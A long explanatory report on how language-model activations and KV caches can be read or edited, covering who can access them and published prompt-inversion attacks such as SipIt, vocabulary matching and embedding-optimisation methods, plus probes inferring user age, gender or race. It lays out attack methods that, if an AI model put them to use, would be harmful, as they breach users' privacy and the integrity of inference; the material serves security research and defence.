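# Privacy and security risks of reading and editing a language model's internal activations

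## What are internal activations, and who can reach them?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, which then stay fixed. To produce each token of a response, the computer uses the weights and the prompt to calculate many intermediate numbers, called activations or hidden states. These encode the prompt, so someone who can read them may learn what the user wrote. Editing them may also change the model's answer without changing the prompt or the weights.

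Most people who handle activations do so to run the model efficiently, study it, or catch misuse. Security depends first on who else can reach the activations, and that access depends on where in the computation they arise and where the software stores them.

### One prompt from start to finish

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, demonstrated a tool for inspecting running models using the four words "The truth is the" and the model Llama-3.1-8B. This is an open-weight model from Meta, so anyone can download its weights and run it. Like most current language models, it is a transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps such a model goes through.

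Software first splits the text into tokens, here most likely one per word, and finds each token in a vocabulary of 128,000 entries. Each entry has its own row in a table of weights called the embedding matrix. In this model, each row is a vector, or ordered list, of 4,096 numbers. At this point, the vector for "truth" is the same in every prompt that contains the word.

The vectors then go through 32 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of this process that most researchers now use. Each position in the text has one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from that vector and adds its result back in, so after any layer the vector equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that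 the residual stream is therefore the only channel through which the model's components communicate across layers and positions. This matters for security because the residual vectors of all positions at one layer contain everything about the prompt that the later layers can use to produce the output.

Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions. It multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the final "the", the block takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own, scales the results, and converts them into proportions that sum to one. It mixes the values in those proportions and adds the mixture to the residual stream of "the". This is how information about "truth" ends up in the vector for "the".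 Each layer has 32 attention heads that do this in parallel. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into 14,336 numbers, which researchers call neurons, and then compresses the result back to 4,096.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final position's vector into 128,000 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. It needs only the final position because no position can draw on later ones, so only the last has access to the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this explanation for another 32-layer model of the same width.

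The process then repeats with five tokens instead of four. Later tokens don't affect the keys and values of the first four, so the software keeps these in the graphics processor's memory instead of recomputing them. This store is called the key-value cache, or KV cache. *MultiAlloc* (2026), a paper on compressing the cache, distinguishes a "prefilling" phase, which processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache, from a "decoding" phase, which adds one token at a time. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calls the cache "write-once per token and read-forever". An altered entry would therefore be used in computing every later token until the conversation ends or the software discards the entry.

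### How large the arrays are

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers and a width of 4,096 for the 8-billion-weight model. With one residual vector per token per layer, a 1,000-token prompt produces 1,000 × 32 × 4,096, or about 131 million numbers. At 16-bit precision (two bytes per number), they take up 262 megabytes, while the text itself takes up roughly 4 kilobytes at the tokenizer's usual 3.94 characters of English per token. Serving software normally discards most of these numbers as soon as the next layer has used them.

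The cache is what it does keep. Each token needs a key and a value, in 32 layers, for 8 heads, with 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

*KV-LTM* (2026), a proposal for using caches as the long-term memory of personal assistants, gives the same figure for Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 131 megabytes of cache. (The match with the earlier 131 is a coincidence. That figure was a count of numbers, while this one is a count of bytes, and the cache holds half as many numbers as the full set of hidden states.) Meta made the cache a quarter of the size it would otherwise be by having each group of four attention heads share one set of keys and values.

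The weights of the same model take up about 16 gigabytes and are identical for every user and every request. A thief who copies them learns how the model works but not what a particular customer typed. Activations are computed anew for each request, so a thief who wanted the customer's text would look there. Editing the weights affects everyone who uses that copy of the model, while editing activations normally affects one run, unless several requests reuse the same cached text, such as an operator's standing instructions.

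The cache's size also affects security. Singh calculates that a single conversation of 128,000 tokens with Llama-3-70B needs 42 gigabytes of cache on top of 140 gigabytes of weights, while one common accelerator holds 80 gigabytes. Other designs need less per token. DeepSeek-V2 stores a compressed form that takes about 0.07 megabytes per token, compared with 0.33 for Llama-3-70B, but the total still grows in proportion to the length of the text. To save money, operators move caches to ordinary memory and solid-state drives and share them between requests and machines, and each such move adds a place where somebody can reach the data.

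*KV-LTM* goes further and proposes keeping the cache of every session. In its scenario for an 8B model, a shared 500-token instruction takes up 65.5 megabytes, about 0.005% of the state that accumulates over a year, which implies a total of somewhat over a terabyte. Unlike an ordinary cache, which is a by-product that soon disappears, this one would be a lasting record of a person's conversations.

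### Reading and writing

Reading activations means obtaining a copy of them, either during the run or from wherever the software stored them. The usual legitimate tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score. The simplest kind multiplies each token's vector by one learned vector and averages the results. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The model has to compute those activations anyway, so running the probe is the only extra computation. Their best probes did about as well as full language models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the new methods did little to reduce the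 success of attackers who adapt to them. Google nonetheless runs misuse probes in the public version of Gemini, which makes reading activations an established part of operating a commercial service.

Reading activations does not change the model's output. Someone allowed to read them for one purpose can keep a copy and analyse it later for another.

Writing to activations means changing their values before the next step of the computation uses them. People add to, replace or delete these values for legitimate purposes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds a direction in six open-weight models that separates prompts mentioning a real user from prompts mentioning an AI evaluator. It then adds a scaled copy of that direction to the activations to push the models towards or away from treating a conversation as a test. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues replaced values, leaving the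 prompt and weights unchanged. Halfway through the model, at the last position of "The truth is the", they set three of the 14,336 neurons to a fixed number, and the output had "lie" where it would have had "truth".

Systems that run language models routinely delete cached data. Some of the memory-saving methods that Singh reviews drop cached tokens that seem unlikely to matter, and others round the stored values to as few as two bits. So a cache that differs from what the model first computed is not by itself evidence of tampering.

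### Who is in a position to do either

The table lists technical capability. A "yes" means that the position allows it, and it is not a report that anyone has misused it.

| Who | Read | Write | What is within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | yes | yes | every request it serves |
| Cloud host | yes, unless trusted hardware prevents it | yes, with the same exception | the memory of the machines it rents out |
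| Node in collaborative inference | yes | yes | the states that pass through its layers |
| Operator of a cache store | yes | yes | stored keys and values |
| Auditor | if the provider grants it | only with deeper access | whatever the provider exposes |
| User of a remote interpretability service | yes | yes | the user's own requests |
| Anyone running an open-weight model | yes | yes | that person's own copy |

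The cloud host is on the list because whoever administers a computer can normally copy or overwrite its memory. Trusted execution environments, a form of hardware isolation, are meant to prevent this.

Collaborative inference means running one model across several machines or parties, each holding some of the layers. In Petals, a peer-to-peer system of this type, hidden states pass from one participant's machine to the next. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed prompts from such states. They assumed a "curious-but-honest" participant, which follows the protocol but keeps what it receives. However, each participant's machine computes the next hidden states and sends them on, and nothing in the arrangement itself stops it from sending altered ones. Dong and colleagues also point out that a Petals server must know the full weights to choose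 which layers to host, so it is well equipped to interpret the hidden states it receives.

*Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan, 2025) describes an attacker who can read and write the keys and values in the cache store but cannot change the weights or the prompt. In the paper, the attacker could gain access through a system that saves caches for reuse, or when cached data moves between a protected processor and an unprotected accelerator. The paper assumes this access and studies its consequences. Gaining the access is a separate and probably harder problem.

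Remote interpretability services deliberately offer both kinds of access. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, hosts large open-weight models on its own machines and inserts a researcher's code into the computation. "Getters" in that code read values from the model, and "setters" write values back. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, researchers can now use NDIF for free. Several users share one loaded model at the same time, so the service has to confine each user's edits to that user's request.

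### Three levels of access

Auditors' access varies more than that of any other group in the table, because it depends on what the developer agrees to. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities of output tokens or the ability to observe activations. White-box access covers all the internals and lets an evaluator change internal states as well as view them. External evaluators of the leading companies' models often get only black-box access.

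Papers use "white-box" and "black-box" in different ways. For Charnock and colleagues, a developer can provide white-box access through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. Security researchers often use "white-box" to mean that the attacker has the weights. Dong and colleagues follow that usage and call an attacker "black-box" who sees the hidden states but lacks the weights, which is grey-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which meaning applies, because the success rate of a "black-box" attack may still depend on seeing the model's internals.

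The levels also do not fit every row of the table. The operator of a cache store can read and overwrite one kind of internal state, but may have neither the weights nor a way to send the model a prompt. Besides depth of access, people differ in whether they can edit internal state and in whose requests those edits affect.

### Confidentiality, integrity and permission

Security engineers call data confidential when only those entitled to it can learn it. Reading a user's activations without that entitlement breaches confidentiality, even if the reader never turns the numbers back into text. Integrity means that the data and the computation are what the responsible party intended, and an unauthorised edit breaks it. Ganesh and colleagues also distinguish attacks on availability, which corrupt the cache just to make the output useless. An attacker can breach either confidentiality or integrity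 alone, for example by copying activations for months without altering any, or by overwriting a block of cache without being able to interpret what it held.

Here, an act is "unauthorised" if the party responsible for the system has not permitted it. The same operation can therefore be authorised in one case and unauthorised in another. A Google engineer who runs a probe over a middle layer of Gemini may copy the same kind of vector as a stranger's machine that secretly keeps the hidden states passing through it. A provider can also authorise a reading of activations that its users never agreed to, which leaves the system's security intact but may violate the users' privacy.

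Someone who downloads Llama and edits its activations at home breaches nobody's confidentiality or integrity, because the system is their own. The edit may still do harm, for instance if it makes the model answer requests that it would otherwise refuse, but the same person could also retrain the model, so the risk to assess is how much the edit adds to what retraining already allows. An attack on somebody else's running system has a victim, either the user whose prompt leaks or the one who receives the altered answer, and the attacker must first gain one of the positions in the table. Researchers who experiment on their own copy of an open-weight model skip that step, so they can measure what an edit does once somebody has access, but not how hard that access is to get.

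## Can a prompt be rebuilt from a model's hidden states?

An attacker can usually rebuild a prompt if they have the model's weights and the hidden state at every position of the prompt. Researchers have recovered short prompts word for word this way, and prompts of several thousand tokens with scattered errors. An attacker without the weights can still recover a lot of the prompt, but normally has to train a decoder on prompts of their own whose hidden states they can observe.

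Engineers had some reason to expect that a prompt could not be rebuilt from hidden states. A transformer layer rescales its vectors, mixes information across positions and applies functions that flatten some differences, and any of these steps can turn two inputs into the same output. Some designs for private inference depend on that expectation. In these designs, the user's device runs the first few layers and sends only the resulting hidden states to a server, so the text itself never leaves the device.

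### Why different prompts give different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a transformer of the usual kind almost surely gives every prompt its own hidden state. A function is injective if no two inputs share an output. The function here takes a prompt s and returns r(s; θ_T), the vector at the last token after the final layer, where θ_T stands for all the weights after T steps of training. According to the theorem, with probability one,

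s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for every pair of prompts up to the model's maximum length. The probability comes from the random numbers that developers assign to the weights before training starts.

Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. Every part of the model (matrix multiplication, the exponentials in attention, the rescaling of vectors, smooth activation functions) is real-analytic, meaning that it exactly equals a power series near any point. The distance is therefore real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the last tokens differ, the researchers switch off the layers, so that the final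 state is the last token's embedding plus its position embedding. If the difference comes earlier, they set one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first mismatch, so that the difference reaches the final state.

Second, developers draw the starting weights from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, so the chance of landing on a set with no volume is zero. Training keeps the chance of a collision at zero for any finite number of steps, because each step of gradient descent is also a real-analytic map. It can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into a set that has none.

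The theorem requires real-analytic activation functions and step sizes between 0 and 1. As stated, it covers gradient descent on the full dataset or on batches, but not Adam, a method that rescales each step and that developers mostly use to train large models. Someone can also create collisions deliberately by giving two vocabulary entries exactly the same embedding, so that prompts that differ only in those two tokens produce identical states. The proof doesn't apply to quantised models, because rounding weights to a coarse grid breaks the assumption of continuous values.

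### How far apart the states are

The theorem treats two states as different even if they differ only in the hundredth decimal place, but computers store far fewer digits. Llama-3.1-8B's final state has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each allows at most 2^65,536 distinct vectors. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once the length passes about 3,900 tokens, and the model accepts much longer prompts. Some long prompts must therefore share a final state on a real machine, even though the theorem guarantees different states when numbers are exact. However, nearly all of these prompts would be random strings that nobody types, and the argument doesn't apply to a set with one vector per token.

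To see how close ordinary prompts come to colliding in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and code, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion or so pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none at any layer. They tested the GPT-2 and Gemma-3 families, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories-33M. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end.

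In a harder test, they took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the resulting states, more than 343 billion pairs per model. Neither GPT-2 Small nor Gemma3-1B produced a collision. Rounding the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits produced no collisions either, and the smallest distances between states grew.

These tests can't rule out collisions among prompts that nobody sampled, and they didn't use optimisation to search for colliding pairs. But a few unusual collisions elsewhere wouldn't protect a user with an ordinary prompt. The tests used finished models, so they also give some evidence about the effects of Adam and quantisation, where the theorem leaves a gap.

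### Rebuilding a prompt one token at a time

Injectivity means that the hidden states contain enough information to identify the prompt, but it doesn't provide a way to recover it. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, recovers the prompt by using the fact that the state at each position doesn't depend on later tokens. For example, the state at position 2 depends only on the first two tokens.

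Suppose the whole vocabulary is a, b and c, and the victim's prompt is "a b". The attacker has a copy of the model and two leaked vectors from one of its layers, one for each token in the prompt.

1. The attacker runs the model on "a", on "b" and on "c", and compares each resulting vector with the first leaked one. Only "a" matches, so the first token is "a".
2. The attacker runs "a a", "a b" and "a c", and compares the vectors at the second position with the second leaked one. Only "a b" matches, so the second token is "b".

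This takes at most six checks, while trying every possible two-token prompt would take nine. The difference grows very quickly with prompt length. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, SipIt needs at most T × |V| checks, while there are |V|^T possible prompts. With 128,000 vocabulary entries and 1,000 tokens, that is at most 1.28 × 10^8 checks, compared with 128,000^1000 possible prompts, a number with more than 5,000 digits.

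SipIt rarely has to try the whole vocabulary for each token, because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, it recovered all 50 ten-token test prompts exactly, trying about 270 candidates per token, or 0.2% of the vocabulary. Each prompt took about nine minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. At the same rate per token, a 1,000-token prompt would take around 15 hours, but an attacker who has copied the states can run the algorithm offline at any time. On the smaller GPT-2 Small, 20-token prompts took 28 seconds on average, compared with over an hour when the algorithm tried tokens in random order. The longest prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues inverted had 200 tokens.

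To use the method, an attacker needs the model's weights to compute the candidates' states, and the leaked state at every position to recover the tokens one at a time. The theorem holds even for the final state alone, so in principle that one vector identifies the prompt. But there are 128,000^1000 possible prompts, too many to check, and Nikolaou and colleagues left finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector to future work.

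Słowikowski and Majewski studied the same problem in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026), using GPT-2 Small and ten-token prompts from web pages. For each position, they used gradient descent to adjust a vector that didn't have to match any real token, until the model turned it into something close to the leaked state. They then searched the vector's nearest neighbours for the real token. They recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly in their standard setting and 97.5% of 200 prompts in their most thorough one. In their abstract, they attribute the increase to widening the search from 2,000 neighbours to 10,000, but they also doubled the number of optimisation steps. In another of their tests, more steps alone raised the rate to about 84%, so the wider search probably accounts for only part of the gain. On 100 of the same prompts, SipIt recovered every one exactly and was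 about 47 times as fast as the thorough setting.

The errors fell mostly on "the", "and", "of" and commas. The embeddings of these common tokens lie close together, so a small error can lead to the wrong one, while those of names, technical terms and digits are further apart. An exact-match rate therefore understates how much private information leaks, since a reconstruction with one wrong comma counts as a failure even if it reveals a diagnosis. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary prose, though they didn't test this.

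They also found that an attacker doesn't need the original text to tell when a reconstruction has failed. Anyone with the weights can run the recovered text through the model and compare the resulting hidden states with the leaked ones. By the end of a ten-token prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong reconstructions than for correct ones.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) had earlier published a similar attack, called vocabulary matching, in *Hidden No More*. It also recovers the prompt from left to right by comparing candidates' states with the leaked ones. Nikolaou and colleagues say that it uses a language model to rank the candidates but has to score the whole vocabulary before choosing a token, and that it lacks a proof that the match is unique. Thomas and colleagues report nearly perfect recovery on several current open-weight models,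 including when the user's side had shuffled the states or added noise to them for protection.

### Long prompts and large models

The practical evidence on long prompts comes mainly from Dong and colleagues. They consider both the curious-but-honest participant in Petals and a safety auditor who behaves the same way, whom a company has allowed to read hidden states to detect falsehoods or attacks.

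Two of their four attacks use the model's weights and search for all the tokens at once instead of from left to right. The attacker starts with a made-up embedding at each position, runs these through the model's early layers, and adjusts them to bring the resulting states closer to the leaked ones. The attacker then picks the real token nearest to each embedding. The simpler version, Embedding Recovery, adjusts the embeddings directly and works well for shallow layers. In deeper layers the gradients explode, reaching around 10^12 by layer 8, and the search becomes unreliable. Token Basis Selection avoids this by building each embedding as a mixture of about 4,000 fixed vectors and adjusting only the proportions.

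Dong and colleagues mostly report token F1, which combines the share of the prompt's tokens that the attack recovered with the share of the attack's output that was correct. In tests on Llama-2-7B with prompts of up to 63 tokens, the Embedding Recovery attack scored 88.22 out of 100 using hidden states from layer 2 and recovered more than half of the prompts exactly. The Token Basis Selection attack scored 55.97 using the last of the 32 layers and recovered about 4% exactly.

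In one example, Token Basis Selection recovered a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens from the middle-layer states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a token F1 of 86.88, so very roughly one token in eight was wrong or missing. In a separate comparison on the 25 longest prompts of each dataset, the best settings averaged 96.7 and 97.88 on two health-related datasets and somewhat less on programming questions. The method recovered none of these long prompts exactly. Typical errors were stray fragments of other languages and near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", which changes the meaning of a sentence about someone's private life.

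The model seems to matter as much as the prompt length. With Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model for programming, the same attack exactly recovered 64% of the 50 longest prompts in one programming dataset and half of the 50 longest in another. Dong and colleagues suspect the cause is a small architectural difference, a constant that Qwen models add when they compute queries, keys and values. They didn't test this because it would have required training comparable models from scratch.

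Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, attacked even larger models, in a setting where four participants each run a quarter of the layers. The last participant sees only states that have passed through three quarters of the model. From these states, they recovered 88.4% of the tokens in airline reviews with Llama-65B, while the best earlier method recovered 22.8%. They first optimised the embeddings, with a penalty for straying from those of real tokens. Then, working from left to right, they checked a short list of candidates at each position: the tokens nearest to the optimised embedding and those to which a separate language model assigns high probability.

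Qu and colleagues also describe an exhaustive search that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position, and show that it would recover the prompt perfectly. They call it intractable because it requires running the model once per vocabulary entry for every token in the prompt. Yet SipIt and vocabulary matching use essentially this search, and both work in practice. The difference is partly due to model size, since SipIt recovered prompts from models of up to 8 billion weights, while Qu and colleagues attacked models of about 65 to 70 billion. Even so, any estimate of privacy risk based on exhaustive search being impossible is probably out of date.

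One of the paper's examples qualifies the finding that names and numbers are the easiest tokens to recover. In an airline review that was recovered almost completely, the flight number JP650 became "pp250" and the 28th of August became the 8th. A few ordinary words near the beginning were also wrong or missing, but everything from the aircraft type onwards was correct. This is only one case, but the errors included details that would identify the passenger's flight, and they all came near the start, where the search has the least context.

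### Attackers without the weights

An attacker who can't run the model can learn from examples how its hidden states correspond to text. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) did this in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* for systems like Petals, where a participant can send prompts and observe the resulting states that reach their own server. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows only the parts of the model hosted on the attacker's server.

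Luo and colleagues ran "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and the same sentence with "cat" through the first layer of two models. The hidden states differed a lot at the fourth position, where the word changed, but only slightly at later positions, even though those can draw on the changed word. A hidden state thus depends mostly on its own token, and the states for "the" from many different sentences form their own cluster. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to identify each token from its hidden state alone. An error at one position then doesn't affect the next, whereas a wrong token in SipIt would spoil every later comparison.

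When the attacker's example texts resembled the victim's, the classifier recovered more than 90% of the tokens, and about 200 examples of each token were enough. But when Luo and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia and tested it on a set of questions and answers, accuracy at layer 32 of GPT-2 fell from 98% to 61%. This was mainly because about a quarter of the tokens in the new texts had never appeared in training. They then inserted the missing tokens into random sequences and ran those through the model to get more training examples, which brought accuracy back above 90%. So the attacker doesn't need to know what the victim writes about, as long as they can query the model freely.

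With a tight limit on queries and no example texts, accuracy was typically above 50%. A language model fills the remaining gaps in this version of the attack, so some of the recovered text is a plausible guess. Deeper layers give more protection against an attacker without the weights. With one example per token, picking the nearest example identified 77% of tokens at layer 2 of GPT-2 but only 11% at layer 30. For an attacker with the weights, SipIt's running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

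Dong and colleagues describe two more options for an attacker without the weights. In one, the attacker first checks whether the model descends from a public one. The detectors they trained for this could tell almost perfectly whether a set of states came from a relative of Llama-2, Llama-3 or Qwen2.5. The attacker then trains the public ancestor to imitate the target's states and runs the weight-based attack on the imitation. This worked poorly. Against a medical version of Llama-3, it reached a token F1 of about 43 on mental-health prompts and about 30 on programming prompts.

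The other option is to train a translation model to turn hidden states into text. Dong and colleagues report a token F1 of 81.6 with this method for prompts of about 1,000 tokens, close to their result with the weights. Results depended heavily on the training examples. On prompts averaging 26 tokens from the same source as the training data, the translation model recovered 61% exactly, but one trained on general instructions produced nothing meaningful for long programming prompts. Errors are also harder to spot than in the weight-based attacks, which leave visible nonsense in the text, because the translation model's output is fluent even when it leaves out whole sentences, as it sometimes does.

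### Closed models, rounding errors and partial leaks

The models in these experiments, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 that Dong and colleagues attacked, are open-weight, so none of the results demonstrates an attack on a closed commercial model. SipIt requires the model's weights, as does vocabulary matching in its basic form. However, Ritual's blog post on vocabulary matching, *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, mentions extensions of the attack to two private-inference schemes, STIP and Centaur, in settings with closed weights. The classifier and the translation model should in principle work against closed models, because they need only pairs of prompts and hidden states. An outside auditor who may submit prompts and read activations could collect such pairs. Someone who stole a file of old activations from a closed model, but couldn't send the model prompts,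 could use neither method.

Keeping a model's weights secret also protects less against some attackers than others. An administrator who can copy a server's memory can normally copy the weights as well as the activations. And a company's private model may be a lightly adapted version of a public one. Qu and colleagues recovered 85.4% of tokens from Guanaco-65B, a fine-tuned version of Llama, when the attacker knew the original weights but not the fine-tuning changes held by other participants. The attacker also knew that the changes were made with LoRA, a common method that restricts them to small matrices added to fixed weights. This result is far better than Dong and colleagues' for a fine-tuned model, but the two groups used different prompts, models and measures.

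Rounding may not stop an attacker from rebuilding a prompt. The same model gives slightly different numbers on different hardware, so an attacker's candidate may never match a leaked state exactly. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt still works as long as the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between any two candidates at that position. Their test with 4-bit weights is consistent with this, but if the attacker's copy has the same rounded weights as the victim's, the two agree anyway and the test doesn't show how much disagreement the method survives. Dong and colleagues' translation model recovered almost as much when the victim's model used 8-bit or 4-bit weights. Their weight-based attack was more fragile, and deliberate noise of the kind used to protect privacy defeated it at every level they tried.

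Leaks can also be incomplete. All of these attacks need only one layer, so missing layers matter little. Missing positions are a bigger problem for SipIt, which can't start in the middle of a prompt unless the attacker knows or guesses the beginning. The attacker may be able to do that when the prompt opens with an operator's standard instructions. Luo and colleagues' classifier processes each position separately, so it wouldn't need the beginning. Nikolaou and colleagues also suggest that SipIt is a natural fit for a leaked KV cache. An attacker could compare candidates' keys and values in the same way, but the theorem is about hidden states.

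The largest gap in the evidence concerns leaks of a single final state. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is in effect handling the user's verbatim text and should have the same data-protection duties. Their experiments support this for a full set of states from an open-weight model, but they have shown only that a single vector corresponds to a unique text, not that anyone can find that text. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt at the easier goal of recovering the prompt's subject. A small network turns one state of 2,048 numbers into 48 artificial tokens, which a second model takes as input in place of word embeddings. The attacker trains the network in advance by running public prompts through a public copy of the victim's model. This kind of reconstruction can reveal the subject of a conversation even if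 it gets every sentence wrong.

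## What else do activations reveal about users and about the model?

A probe can estimate traits such as a user's age or health from the activations, without reconstructing the prompt and even if the user never stated them. Probes do very well on invented conversations, but the evidence on real people is much weaker. Activations also expose the developer's information, such as hidden instructions and, in some circumstances, the weights of individual layers.

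### How a probe infers something the user never stated

The simplest kind of probe is linear. It computes a score from one activation vector h:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h, and b is a learned constant. The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) trains probes to predict whether sharing a piece of information is appropriate. It uses a common type of probe that converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s).

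Suppose h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b is −0.5. The score is 0.6, which gives a probability of about 65%. Whoever runs the probe picks a threshold. This probe would label the user as having the trait at a threshold of 50%, but not at 80%. Raising the threshold wrongly labels fewer people as having the trait but misses more people who do have it.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. If someone asks about pensions and hearing aids, those words hint at the person's age. The activations encode the words, so a probe can detect the hint even if age has no effect on the answer. An eavesdropper can infer the person's age either way, but someone who wants to know whether the model treats older users differently would have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

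### Age, gender and education

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had a given trait. After the user's last message, they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the activations at its last token. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

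An eavesdropper who only copies activations can't add a sentence to the conversation, but this would make their probes only slightly less accurate. Chen and colleagues also trained probes on the last token of the user's own message, and these were right 91% to 96% of the time.

They then had 19 people use the chatbot to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. After six turns, the probes were right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. Averaged over all turns, including early ones that offered little information, the probes were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

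Even 78% is lower than the roughly 86% accuracy of labelling every participant an adult woman with a degree. All 19 had a degree, 11 were women, and probably all were between 18 and 64, which is one category in this study. The probes had no information about the group's makeup, so this doesn't make them useless, but the study can't show how well they would distinguish people in a more mixed group.

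Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, questions the results on invented conversations. He trained a classifier on short sequences of words or characters from the chat text, without any activations, and it was right 92% to 98% of the time. The published results for the probes with the added sentence all fall within its margin of error. The text was enough to predict the trait because the language models had written the conversations to reveal it. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model internally represents who the user is.

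This objection weakens a claim about the model more than it weakens the privacy concern. A participant in collaborative inference who receives only hidden states could still learn the trait from them without reconstructing the text. A provider that already has the text may gain little from the probe except speed.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided some of the problem by training their probes only on introductions in which the user either stated a trait or gave no information. They then applied the probes to 14,000 templated conversations with three open-weight models. When a simulated user mentioned foods and hobbies stereotypically associated with Asian people but did not state a race, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. The models' answers rarely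 revealed such associations. When the user asked directly about such a trait, the answers named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time.

The association can also be wrong. When users stated their gender and then talked about interests stereotypical of another, the probes in Llama 3.1 8B indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Some probes also drifted towards "child" in conversations that contained no clue about age. Anyone who stores such readings may therefore be storing false information about people.

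There is still little evidence from real users. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy research focuses too much on memorised training data, finds that only 5.8% of published work concerns inferring traits from indirect evidence, and much of that work is about older systems. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) compares a language model's guesses about 1,057 real users, based on sanitised chat logs, with demographic data about the same people. Researchers could adapt this design by running probes on the same conversations, which would show how much activations reveal beyond the text.

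### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An attacker could ask such a model where a user lives, but it may make a plausible guess based on the question instead of using the activations.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and their system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes one activation vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector h. The error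 is the squared distance between the two vectors:

‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and rewards the verbaliser, through reinforcement learning, for descriptions that lead to a smaller one. The idea is that a description that lets the reconstructor recover the vector must contain much of the information in it.

This goal does not require the description to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation between activations. Reinforcement learning raised that to 60% to 80%, and the descriptions became more informative.

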